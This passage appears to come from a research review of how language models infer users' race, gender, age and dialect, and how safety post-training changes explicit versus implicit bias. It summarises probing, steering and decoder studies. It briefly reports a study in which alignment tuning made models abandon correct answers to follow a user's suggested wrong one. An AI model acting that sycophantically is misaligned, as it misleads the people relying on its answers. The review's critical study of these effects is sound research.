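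Some of this may be probe error. The probe learned from short introductions, and its readings of Gemma became more random for most attributes in long neutral conversations. But the models' responses sometimes changed in the same direction as the readings. When asked for a story about "my culture" after stereotypically Asian topics, Llama wrote about a festival of Korean street food and K-pop. When users' topics conflicted with their stated gender, Gemma mentioned the gender stereotypically associated with those topics 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in reply to requests for advice or creative writing.

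### What steering adds

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti asked models to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria. As they steered more strongly along the race direction, the answers moved from one country to the other. Steering along the class direction similarly changed whether the models placed the user in Manhattan or the South Bronx.

Steering results like these show that a direction affects the model's output, but they don't show that it represents the user, so they don't fully answer Garg's objection. Strengthening a direction that encoded only "words typical of women" could also change a clothing recommendation from suits to dresses.

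Another problem is that researchers can push activations far beyond the values that ordinary messages produce, so a large effect doesn't prove that the weaker natural signal was affecting the answer. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that as they pushed activations further, the answers mentioned the target group more and more, until they contained only the group's name.

Steering at moderate strength could move models back to the identity a user had stated. Afterwards, the stated group had the lowest surprisal in more than 77% of conversations, despite the stereotyped topics. When the user had stated no identity, steering toward the probe's "no information" class mostly failed, and the models' answers to requests for advice and stories mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A developer who wanted a model to make no assumption about its user would need this second kind of steering.

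Removing a signal that was already present comes closer to testing whether the model used it. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the operation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

which sets the activations along that direction to zero. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, did this with directions from matched conversations. Each pair covered the same topics, but one version contained implicit cues to race, gender or age. Both ended with a request for five movies.

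Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with White users had no significant effect on any. Where cues had a strong effect, the conversations that changed the activations most also tended to change the recommendations most, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing the direction could suppress the change, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. However, removing the influence of one attribute without affecting another worked only in some models and for some attributes.

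These directions capture everything the cue changed. If a user mentions Kwanzaa and the model recommends a film about Black history, the model may have inferred the user's race or just stayed on the topic. Removing the directions would suppress the recommendation in either case.

### What models reveal when asked

Asking a chatbot what it infers about its user is easy but can be very misleading. When simulated users in the study by Neplenbroek and colleagues asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of conversations, even when the probe gave a clear reading. Auditors who relied on such questions would have concluded that the models inferred almost nothing about their users.

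Bouchaud and Ramaciotti observed a similar contrast in career advice. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of requests made "as a man" or "as a woman" and asked for more context. It did answer when its stored memory of the user contained only a sport, and it recommended the stereotypically male job in 83% of cases with a male-associated sport and 63% with a female-associated one. This fits training that taught GPT-5 to react to stated gender but not to hints of it. But the sport might have affected the advice without GPT-5 inferring gender, and outsiders can't check its activations because they aren't public.

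*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the AI research organization Transluce, found that asking Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions often recovered its inferences about users well. The questions worked less well for gender, perhaps because models are more reluctant to discuss it. In real conversations with users who had reported their gender, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama named the right gender only 26% of the time in free text and 6% in multiple choice. A system that read the model's activations was right 47% of the time, which is still poor for a choice among three options.

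*Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, another blog post, describes an experiment in which steering a model toward the user's true age group made its stated guesses more accurate. This is weak evidence that the model already represented the user's age, since steering it toward the right answer would improve its guesses even if it didn't.

Models can also assign an identity when the user gives no hint of one. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about the user, it almost always wrote about a woman. In neutral conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues' age probes drifted toward "child" in both Llama and Gemma. The default also depends on the method. A later study used multiple-choice questions and found that the average user inferred by three models, including the same 8B version of Llama, was male, European and middle-income. The models had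 low confidence in these defaults, which therefore don't amount to one fixed picture of an anonymous user.

### Decoders trained on the model's own behavior

Another weakness of training a probe on users' true attributes is that the model can infer the wrong attribute and act on it. Choi and colleagues therefore try to predict the "revealed belief", the attribute that the model's responses imply. If a model answers a question about renewing a driver's license by naming an office in Tokyo, its revealed belief is that the user lives in Japan.

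Their method builds on *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which trains a language model to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They wrote system prompts that revealed an attribute of the user, such as exercising a few times a month, and paired them with questions whose answers should depend on it, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the pairs where the model's response reflected the attribute, which left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Then they trained a copy of Llama, called the decoder, to name the attribute from the activations.

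The decoder received activations only from the user's question, not from the system prompt. The question "How many calories should I be eating per day?" doesn't indicate how often the user exercises, so the model must have carried that information forward from the system prompt. This rules out the simplest version of Garg's objection, that the probe reads the attribute directly from the words whose activations it receives. The model could still be carrying forward the words of the system prompt rather than a conclusion about the user.

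On real conversations, the decoder for the 8B model matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for direct questions. It matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, and predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on true genders. The decoder therefore followed the model's guesses to some extent even when they were wrong. A stricter comparison would train Garg's text classifier on the revealed beliefs too, because the model's guesses also depend on the wording.

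Choi and colleagues also changed the activations until the decoder's prediction changed, then checked the model's responses. Steering worked well with a decoder that read from every layer. A decoder that read from a single middle layer predicted the attribute about as accurately, but steering with it affected the responses much less, even though its prediction had changed.

In another test, they found groups of 8 to 26 neurons linked to France, India or South Korea. Strengthening these neurons changed the country in the biographies the model wrote for its users. The decoder's output changed to match, although it had not been trained on such interventions. This is better evidence than the decoder's accuracy alone, but it covers only nationality and may not hold for race or gender.

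*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) adds a restriction to this approach. One component compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the decoder must answer questions about the model from that list alone. The system can accurately recover user attributes, and researchers can inspect the list to see what an answer was based on. This makes Garg's objection easier to investigate but doesn't resolve it, because the list can still reflect the topics of a conversation.

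### Belief self-distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, use two frozen copies of the same model. The teacher receives a conversation, and the student receives only a multiple-choice question about the user. One learned map, $A$, compresses the teacher's activations into 128 numbers, and another, $B$, adds them to the student's activations:

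$$u = A h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + B u.$$

Training adjusts the two maps until the student's answers match those the model gives with the full conversation. The student never receives the conversation, so any information it uses from it must pass through the 128 numbers.

Changing these numbers altered Llama's answers about its user in 78% of tests, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for random changes of the same size. The advantage over ordinary steering was smaller in OLMo 3 and Qwen3, at 23 and 13 percentage points. The method also changed what the models wrote in stories and recommendations and how often Llama refused harmful requests. But it wasn't very precise, because changing one attribute in Llama also changed the answers about other attributes 37% of the time on average.

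Holmov and colleagues avoid the role-played users that Garg criticized. About half of their data is real conversations with chatbots, and the rest is prompts written to provoke unsafe responses. But they trained the maps to reproduce multiple-choice answers and then measured most of the steering effects with multiple-choice questions, so part of the success follows from how they trained the maps. The 128 numbers might also summarize the conversation's subject, and the student could infer the user's attributes from that by itself.

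Their most important result for safety fine-tuning is that probes trained on stated identities were much worse at predicting inferred ones. They trained these probes on messages with explicit cues, much as Neplenbroek and colleagues had done, and scored them by F1, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. In Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on new messages of the same kind but only 0.43 at predicting the model's inferences in natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the explicit messages.

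This seems to conflict with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that probes trained on explicit statements also work for names. Two differences between the tests may explain this. First, a name is a much clearer cue than most of what people write to chatbots. Second, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured only whether the probe ranked names in the right order, while F1 also depends on the threshold the probe uses to separate groups. A general difference in activations between short introductions and ordinary chats could lower F1 without changing the ranking.

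Fine-tuning on explicit statements may therefore carry over to names more easily than to the vaguer hints in ordinary conversation, which may barely activate the same representation.

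## What safety fine-tuning changes: models compared before and after

The feedback stage, which favors answers that the reward model scores highly, partly determines whether what a model learns about stated identities carries over to names and vaguer hints. A short calculation shows which differences between users this stage can remove.

### What the reward can reach

Take a single prompt. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives response $y$, $\pi(y)$ the probability after training, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximize

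$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as its probabilities move away from the base model's. The constant $\beta$ controls how much this divergence counts against the reward.

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from response 2 to response 1 can't improve the total. The gain in reward, $r_1 - r_2$, must therefore equal the added cost of divergence:

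$$r_1 - r_2 = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\right].$$

Rearranging gives the odds between the two responses in the ideal tuned model, $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}\right).$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) proves the general version, which multiplies every base probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same formula. Since supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, the formula describes only the change made by later training on feedback.

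Suppose the base model gives response A three times as often as response B. If both get the same reward, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If A's reward is lower by $4\beta$, the odds become $3e^{-4}$ to 1, or about 0.05 to 1, and A falls from 75% of the responses to about 5%.

User-conditioned behavior can be detected only by comparing conversations, but the reward model scores them one at a time. Suppose the base model tells some users with unexplained weight loss to see a doctor now and tells the rest to wait a week. It tells 75% of users who give no name to see a doctor now, but only 60% of those who sign as Tyrone. The odds of being told to see a doctor now are 3 to 1 for the first group and 1.5 to 1 for the second.

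| Model | Told to see a doctor, no name | Told to see a doctor, signed Tyrone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 75% | 60% | −15 points |
| Both answers earn equal rewards | 75% | 60% | −15 points |
| "See a doctor" earns $2\beta$ more for everyone | 96% | 92% | −4 points |
| It earns $2\beta$ more with no name and $2.69\beta$ more for Tyrone | 96% | 96% | 0 |

A rater who finds both answers acceptable leaves the gap unchanged. If raters prefer that everyone see a doctor, the gap shrinks to 4 points, but the odds that the model sends Tyrone to a doctor are still half those for other users, so it depends on the name as much as before. The gap is smaller only because nearly everyone now gets the same advice. Closing it completely takes an extra reward of $\beta \ln 2$, about $0.69\beta$, for sending Tyrone to a doctor. A rater who reads only Tyrone's conversation can't know that this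 correction is needed.

Stereotyped replies to stated identities are easier to correct. If a user writes "I am a Black man" and the answer contains a stereotype, a rater can see the fault in that one conversation and mark the answer down. Training can therefore nearly eliminate stereotyped replies to explicit cues while leaving differences in ordinary advice unchanged.

The rewards may be unequal to begin with. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models keep some preferences of the pretrained language models they are built from. During training, a reward model based on Gemma raised its scores for words about agency, while one based on Llama raised its scores for words about communion (warmth toward others). If a reward model also scored the same advice differently when Tyrone asked for it, training could unintentionally widen or narrow the gap.

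The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real network uses the same weights for all of them. Training could remove more than the formula predicts if its effect on prompts that state race carries over to prompts with names, or less if the network learns to react only to particular words.

Training can create a dependence on cues. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* tested base and tuned versions of five models on multiple-choice questions with misleading cues, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably C. The researchers counted how often a model answered correctly without the cue but gave the wrong answer it suggested when the cue was present. Llama 3.1 8B did this 11 times before tuning and about 5,950 times after. For four of the five models, the count before tuning was under 4% of the count after. For the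 fifth, Qwen 2.5, the count fell from 5,580 to about 3,680.

These counts partly depend on how many questions each model could answer without the cue. But the activations of the other four base models also carried only a weak signal specific to the cue, so tuning seems to have created most of this sensitivity rather than exposed it. The cue here was a suggested answer, not an identity cue, but the result shows that the base model's behavior doesn't limit what the tuned model will respond to.

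### Behavior changes before representations do

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside a model when fine-tuning stops a behavior. The researchers trained small models on an artificial language so that they would know exactly what the models had learned. In one version, each symbol could expand into any of six interchangeable pairs of simpler symbols, much as one meaning can be worded in six ways. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only three of the six pairs, without penalizing the other three.

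The missing expansions' share of the models' output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But when these expansions appeared in the input, the models still represented them as equivalent to the others and used them to predict what came next. This ability began to fade only after fine-tuning for orders of magnitude longer.

Suppression and forgetting seem to have different causes. Fine-tuning pushes consistently against the missing expansions, which moves the relevant weights by an amount proportional to $\eta t$, where $\eta$ is the size of each update and $t$ the number of updates. Random variation between batches of training text also moves the weights, but these movements partly cancel, so they add up only to about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. If the consistent push causes suppression and the random movement causes forgetting, cutting $\eta$ to a third should make suppression take three times as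 long and forgetting nine times as long. The measured curves fit both predictions. Forgetting also continued at the same pace after Luo and colleagues switched off the training signal for expansions that the models had already suppressed.

A repeat of the experiment used a model pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned only on English. The model almost stopped writing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only later. If French returned to the training data before that deterioration, the model recovered it immediately, whereas relearning it afterwards was much harder. Two code-writing models showed a similar gap between the two changes only in some cases.

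A safety-tuned model might likewise stop giving worse advice to Black users long before it loses the ability to infer who is Black. But the experiment doesn't show that names would continue to affect the advice, because the suppressed behavior had almost vanished from the output while the ability to interpret the input remained. If a model could still make the inference but didn't use it in its answers, that would count as removal, though the behavior could return quickly with further training.

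Luo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower range of text, so their timescales may not apply to training with rewards. Ordinary fine-tuning also does not target the representation itself, whereas training against a probe would.

Luo and colleagues recount that by 2020, researchers trying to make networks forget selected data had already distinguished suppressed behavior from deleted information. Between 2024 and 2025, several studies of language models found that different prompts, or the models' internal activations, could still reveal abilities that fine-tuning or "unlearning" had apparently removed. Luo and colleagues suggest that those models were at an intermediate stage, where the behavior had changed but the representations had not yet decayed.

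### Stereotypes that survive post-training

Measurements of social stereotypes mostly agree with this account. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They checked which of two sentences each model assigned a higher probability, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply during the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly level through post-training, with small changes for some types of bias.

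The researchers also tested whether base and tuned models represent the stereotypes in the same way. They added noise to the word that names the group, which weakened the preference. Then they restored the original activation at one position in the network and measured how much of the preference returned. Activations from the base model brought back the preference in the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own activations did, and activations from the tuned model also brought it back in the base model.

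The preferences themselves changed only modestly. For stereotypes about professions, they grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5 but shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2. For race, they shrank slightly in all three.

*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons associated with bias in eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. The distribution of these neurons across layers hardly changed between checkpoints. This is weaker evidence, because the same neurons could affect the answer differently after training.

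The reward formula would predict these results for sentences that no rater has scored. However, the models in which Yahia and colleagues exchanged activations had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently to safety training. The tests also score ready-made sentences about other people, while safety fine-tuning mainly changes how a chatbot answers its users.

In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and the models had to choose which worker the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. Instruction tuning reduced these gaps somewhat, but in Mistral and Falcon the gaps before and after tuning had a correlation above 0.98 across occupations.

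They conclude from this that tuning does not substantially change a model's biases, but a correlation can't establish that. If tuning had cut every gap in half, the correlation would still be exactly 1. The result does show that tuning kept the pattern of bias, so the occupations with the largest gaps before tuning still had the largest gaps afterwards.

### Where post-training changes the result

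The changes are larger when a model judges a person whose group the prompt names. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models and about 500 people per task short descriptions that varied several characteristics at once. In one task, both the models and the people took the role of a landlord and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to view a property.

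People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical men. When the prompt stated that an applicant was a trans woman, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar penalty of 0.18 points, while the tuned version rated trans women 0.05 points higher than men. When the prompt stated that an applicant was gay, the base version showed a penalty of 0.12 points, which disappeared after tuning.

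Other models didn't follow this pattern closely. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed almost no effect of any characteristic, and its tuned version rated trans women slightly higher than men but trans men slightly lower. Base models also gave many unusable answers, so their near-zero effects are hard to interpret.

Weeber and colleagues think that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers learned in post-training. To test this, they used BBQ, a benchmark of questions about two people from different groups. In its ambiguous version, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should choose an option meaning "unknown". The benchmark measures how far the wrong answers favor the stereotype.

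They report that base models are more biased on BBQ, but their results are mixed. After tuning, the overall score fell from 12.0 to 4.3 in Qwen 3 8B, rose from 2.3 to 8.6 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.2 to 11.9 in Mistral 7B, and stayed at 6.1 in Llama 3.1 70B. A base model that guesses at random would score near zero, as an unbiased one would, so the increases could mean that tuning taught those two models to answer the questions without teaching them to say when the answer is unknown.

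Training can also create a gap based on an implicit cue. In the hiring tests in *Monocultural Biases*, only graduation years indicated candidates' ages. Post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to choose older applicants, and eight of the ten models changed in this direction. In Olmo, the change came from supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to choose the better-qualified candidate. Learning to use more of the information in a résumé may also make a model more sensitive to the graduation year.

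### Race, color and racial names

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence that training reduces explicit bias but increases implicit bias. It compares the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts about Black people and negative traits, guilt or weapons. An implicit prompt might list "walkman" and "grenade" and ask the model to write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The matching explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that black is more related to one word and white to the other.

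Both kinds of prompt use the words "black" and "white", so "implicit" in this study describes the question rather than the cue. An unbiased model should almost never agree with the explicit statements, and it should link "black" with the negative word on about half of the implicit prompts.

Explicit bias fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% in the tuned one, while implicit bias rose from 64.1% to 91.4%. The fall may overstate the reduction in explicit bias, since a model that agreed or disagreed at random would also score about 50%. The rise in implicit bias is stronger evidence of a change because the tuned model moved away from the neutral value. It is also a larger change than in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, where implicit bias stayed about level during alignment training. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reported a related divergence between responses to stated race and responses to dialect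 in models trained on human feedback.

Sun and colleagues propose that the tuned model doesn't recognize "black" and "white" as racial terms in the implicit prompts, so its safeguards never activate. To test this in the smaller Llama 3 8B, they asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to race or color, then used activation patching to replace the placeholder's activations with those of "black" or "white" from one of the original prompts. Their score is the resulting increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase for "race", so a positive score means the activations favored color.

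| Source of the activations | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" in implicit prompts | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them as colors | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Racially distinctive names in implicit prompts | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| "Black" and "white" in explicit prompts | −0.051 | 0.005 |

In the tuned model, the ambiguous words behaved almost exactly like color words. In another test, the model described its own activations in words, and the tuned version gave 74% fewer race-related descriptions than the base version. Sun and colleagues call this race blindness.

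But the table also shows that tuning made the model associate the names with race much more strongly, which is the opposite of becoming blind to race. The base model's scores are all close to zero, perhaps because it was poor at answering the question about the placeholder. Tuning may have made the model better at distinguishing color from race, so that it interprets "black" in a word list as a color and "DeShawn" as a sign of race.

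The behavioral results for names fit this explanation. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, implicit bias in the tuned 70B model was 38.5%, below the neutral 50%. So at least one implicit cue, a name, triggered the safeguard or something with the same effect.

Sun and colleagues then intervened in the 8B model by taking the activations of "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserting them into the implicit prompts. Bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, and for weapons from 90% to 57.5%. The intervention worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18. This supports the idea that representing race in the early layers makes the biased answer less likely, although 71.2% is still far from neutral.

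Fine-tuning had a larger effect. With help from another language model, the researchers wrote 431 examples in which ambiguous uses of "black" and "white" receive replies about race. Training on these examples reduced the 8B model's implicit bias to about 42%. Its explicit bias fell from 61.1% to 11.5% when they changed only the early layers, and to 0.5% when they changed all layers, but the latter version gave no usable answer 16.8% of the time. The examples also taught the model to bring up racial fairness, so the improvement may not come only from recognizing that the words refer to race.

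The 61.1% is a problem for the proposed mechanism. Before this extra training, the tuned 8B model agreed with biased statements more often than the base 70B model did, so its safeguards were weak even on direct questions about the stereotype. Sun and colleagues observed the large drop in explicit bias in a different model but looked for its cause in the 8B model. They note that larger models tend to have more effective safety training.

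The implicit prompts also may not have measured racial bias at all. When Sun and colleagues told the tuned 70B model to treat "black" and "white" purely as colors, the score was 93.6%, almost the same as without the instruction. English has long associated the color black with danger and guilt, and the model could have followed that convention without any reference to people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That is a defensible standard for harm, but it can't distinguish a hidden racial association from an association with the color.

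The study covers one model family and stereotypes about people other than the user, so it offers only indirect evidence about how models treat users. A user who writes "I am a Black man" is clearly referring to race, not color. The result for names is the most relevant to a user who signs as Tyrone, and it suggests that the safeguard can extend to him. But a request to match DeShawn and Jake with weapons looks much more like a test of bias than a weight-loss question signed with a name does.

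### Refusals and the answers behind them

Sun and colleagues adapted their prompts from *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published by Bai, Wang and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. That study turned the implicit association test, which psychologists use to measure how closely people link groups with traits, into prompts for language models. It found widespread stereotyped associations in models that passed explicit tests of bias. The study examined only finished models, so it showed that the two kinds of test can disagree but not that training caused the disagreement.

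In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar and colleagues conclude more broadly that models resist stereotypes when a question is obviously a test of bias and reproduce them when it isn't. They gave seven tuned models about 45,000 prompts covering nine types of bias, including race, caste and religion. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety tools. They didn't test base models, so even a clear difference between answers to the two kinds of question wouldn't show that safety training caused it.

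The study's own results don't consistently show such a difference. One explicit task asks the model to choose which of two people should receive an opportunity, such as a seat beside the village elders at a feast. The models refused 16.1% of these prompts on average, and 98% of the answers they gave were stereotyped. On sentence completion, which the study classifies as implicit, they refused 9.7% of prompts, and 81.5% of their answers were stereotyped.

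GPT-5.4-mini, the study's clearest example, gave stereotyped answers in 100% of the explicit decisions it answered but only 57% of the sentence completions. It scored 7% on an adapted implicit association test. Four of the seven models had higher average scores on explicit tasks than on implicit ones.

Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training works by making models refuse, and that the answers they still give remain stereotyped. That is possible, but with a refusal rate of 16%, most of the explicit prompts were not refused. The scores also exclude refusals and irrelevant replies, so they cover only usable answers. GPT-OSS-120B's perfect stereotype score on explicit decisions, for example, is based on 136 answers in a task with 2,478 prompts.

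Results also differ between the implicit tasks. Models chose the stereotyped group about 99% of the time when filling in a blank with one of several groups, but chose the stereotyped version 15% to 38% of the time when picking how a story continued. Most of these prompts state the person's group and hide only the purpose of the test, so they can't show how a model reacts to a name or a dialect.

The models' refusals are more convincing evidence. In the fill-in-the-blank task, the models declined 13.6% of prompts that required linking a race with a negative description, but only 3.4% of those that required a positive one. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. The models were thus more likely to refuse to label a group "polluted" than "pure", even though labeling a group "pure" can express the same hierarchy.

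The reward formula may explain this. A rater can see an insult in a single answer and mark it down. Praise for a high-status group, or advice telling Tyrone to wait another week, contains no insult and looks harmless until someone compares it with what the model writes about other groups or tells other users.

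## Dialect and accent as signals of identity

In 1960, the psychologist Wallace Lambert and colleagues introduced the matched guise technique to measure prejudice against languages and dialects. Few listeners admit to this prejudice, and one low rating doesn't prove that the dialect was the reason. In the technique, listeners hear one person speak the same content in two languages or dialects, usually without realizing that it is the same person, and rate each supposed speaker for traits such as intelligence. Only the language or dialect changes, so it explains any consistent difference in the ratings.

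Linguists later applied the technique to African American English. Listeners recognized its speakers as Black more often than chance, and applied racial stereotypes to them even when not told their race.

### From voices to paired texts

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) turned the technique into a test for language models called matched guise probing. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They left a second set of 2,000 tweets untranslated because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different topics.

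The researchers inserted each tweet into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability of 37 adjectives as the next word. For an adjective $x$ and $n$ pairs of texts, the score is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{dialect text } i)}{p(x \mid \text{standard text } i)}.$$

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference on average. If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.6% after every dialect text and 0.5% after every standard text, the score is log 1.2, or about 0.18.

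The adjectives come from the Princeton Trilogy, three studies from 1933, 1951 and 1969 in which Americans picked the words that best described various ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues compared the models' associations with the dialect to the stereotypes from each study and found them closest to those of 1933. GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two models from 2019, linked the dialect most strongly with "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

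When the prompt instead stated that a person was Black, GPT-4's top five adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". GPT-4's ranking is less certain than the others because OpenAI revealed probabilities for only five words at a time, so the researchers had to assume all other adjectives were equally likely.

All these prompts ask the model to judge a person it is quoting, so they measure third-person fairness and not the treatment of users.

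### Jobs, convictions and death sentences

Hofmann and colleagues used the same method to test decisions, replacing the adjectives with 84 occupations. The models were less likely to link speakers of the dialect with a job of any kind. They linked the dialect most weakly to jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier, guard, singer and comedian. Across all models, the strength of the link explained about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige. In GPT-3.5, the relationship with prestige was not statistically significant, according to a preprint of the study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*.

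In two hypothetical trials, the only evidence was one of the tweets, presented as the defendant's statement. The models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence for 27.7% of dialect users and 22.8% of standard English users. GPT-4 convicted 49.8% of dialect users and 35.3% of standard English users, and it chose death sentences for 10.5% and 6.2%, respectively.

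The tweets had nothing to do with any crime, so these rates don't predict what a model would do with a real case file. A small shift in probability could also change a decision, because the researchers counted whichever outcome was more probable after correcting for the model's default preference. The overall rates were fairly arbitrary. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the conviction rate for defendants who used standard English ranged from 30.5% to 89.4%. The direction of the gap between dialect and standard English speakers was more consistent, although the base versions of RoBERTa and T5 chose the death penalty less often for dialect speakers.

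### Model size and human feedback

To compare models, Hofmann and colleagues measured the strength of each model's stereotypes as the average score of the adjectives that Americans had applied to Black people in 1933 minus the average score of the other adjectives. A strength of 0.10 means that the dialect made the stereotypical adjectives about 11% more probable relative to the rest. For stated race, they used the same measure to compare prompts about Black and white people.

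They concluded that larger models have stronger covert stereotypes (those triggered by dialect) and weaker overt ones (those that appear when the prompt states race). Covert stereotypes were stronger in larger models in two of the three model families that came in several sizes. Their strength rose from 0.005 to 0.113 between the smallest and largest T5 and from 0.118 to 0.166 in RoBERTa, but it stayed near 0.09 in GPT-2.

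The claim about overt stereotypes is weaker. GPT-3.5, the only model in the largest size class, had the lowest score, −0.119, but OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. Its predecessor GPT-3, which is about as large but did not have that training, scored 0.135, higher than any of the smaller models. The improvement at the largest size seems to come from later training, not size.

The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 also tests the effect of human feedback. Favorability in the table below is the average rating, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), of the five adjectives the model associated most strongly with the group.

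| Cue and measure | GPT-3, no human feedback | GPT-3.5, human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race, stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Stated race, favorability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect, stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Dialect, favorability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The two changes for stated race are statistically significant, unlike those for dialect. The gap in favorability between the two kinds of cue grew from 0.92 to 2.08, almost entirely because the associations with stated race improved. These results show that human feedback widened the gap but not that it made covert racism worse, although the study is sometimes cited as evidence that it did.

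One would expect this pattern if training suppressed stereotypes only when a prompt states a person's race. However, the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The significance tests compared nine prompt wordings per model, so they could have missed a moderate change in the covert stereotypes. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the differences between the two models to human feedback, but OpenAI had also changed other parts of the training, for example by adding a lot of computer code.

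Their explanation is that developers know about overt racism and work to remove it when they filter training text and collect feedback, but nobody was doing the same for dialect. Feedback may even work against the dialect. Haq and Saldías cite a 2025 study by Mire and colleagues in which reward models were about 4% less accurate on texts in African American English and often preferred standard English. Training with such a reward model would not push the tuned model to drop its associations with the dialect.

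Developers have since replaced GPT-3.5 and this version of GPT-4, which date from 2022 and 2023, but newer models still react to dialect. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji ran matched guise tests on ten open-weight models for *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). They wrote 260 sets of sentences with the same meaning in four varieties of English and measured how strongly the models linked each version with words such as "reliable" and "shady" in prompts about choosing a tenant, neighbor or roommate. According to Dalhousie University's *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

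### Stating an identity or writing in a dialect

Haq and Saldías tested requests from users, which makes their study more relevant to user-conditioned behavior. They asked Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B to complete 2,219 sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, such as "Anarchism in Algeria mainly concerns the history of". They used six versions of the instruction before the sentence, kept the sentence the same, and collected more than 24,000 responses.

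In three versions, the user introduced himself with a line such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive; I need help with this." The fourth was in African American English and began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this". The fifth was in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The last, a plain instruction in standard English with no introduction, served as both the control and the "implicit" version for white users.

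Qwen never refused. Gemma refused 1,743 times, and the rates below are based on 2,201 requests of each kind.

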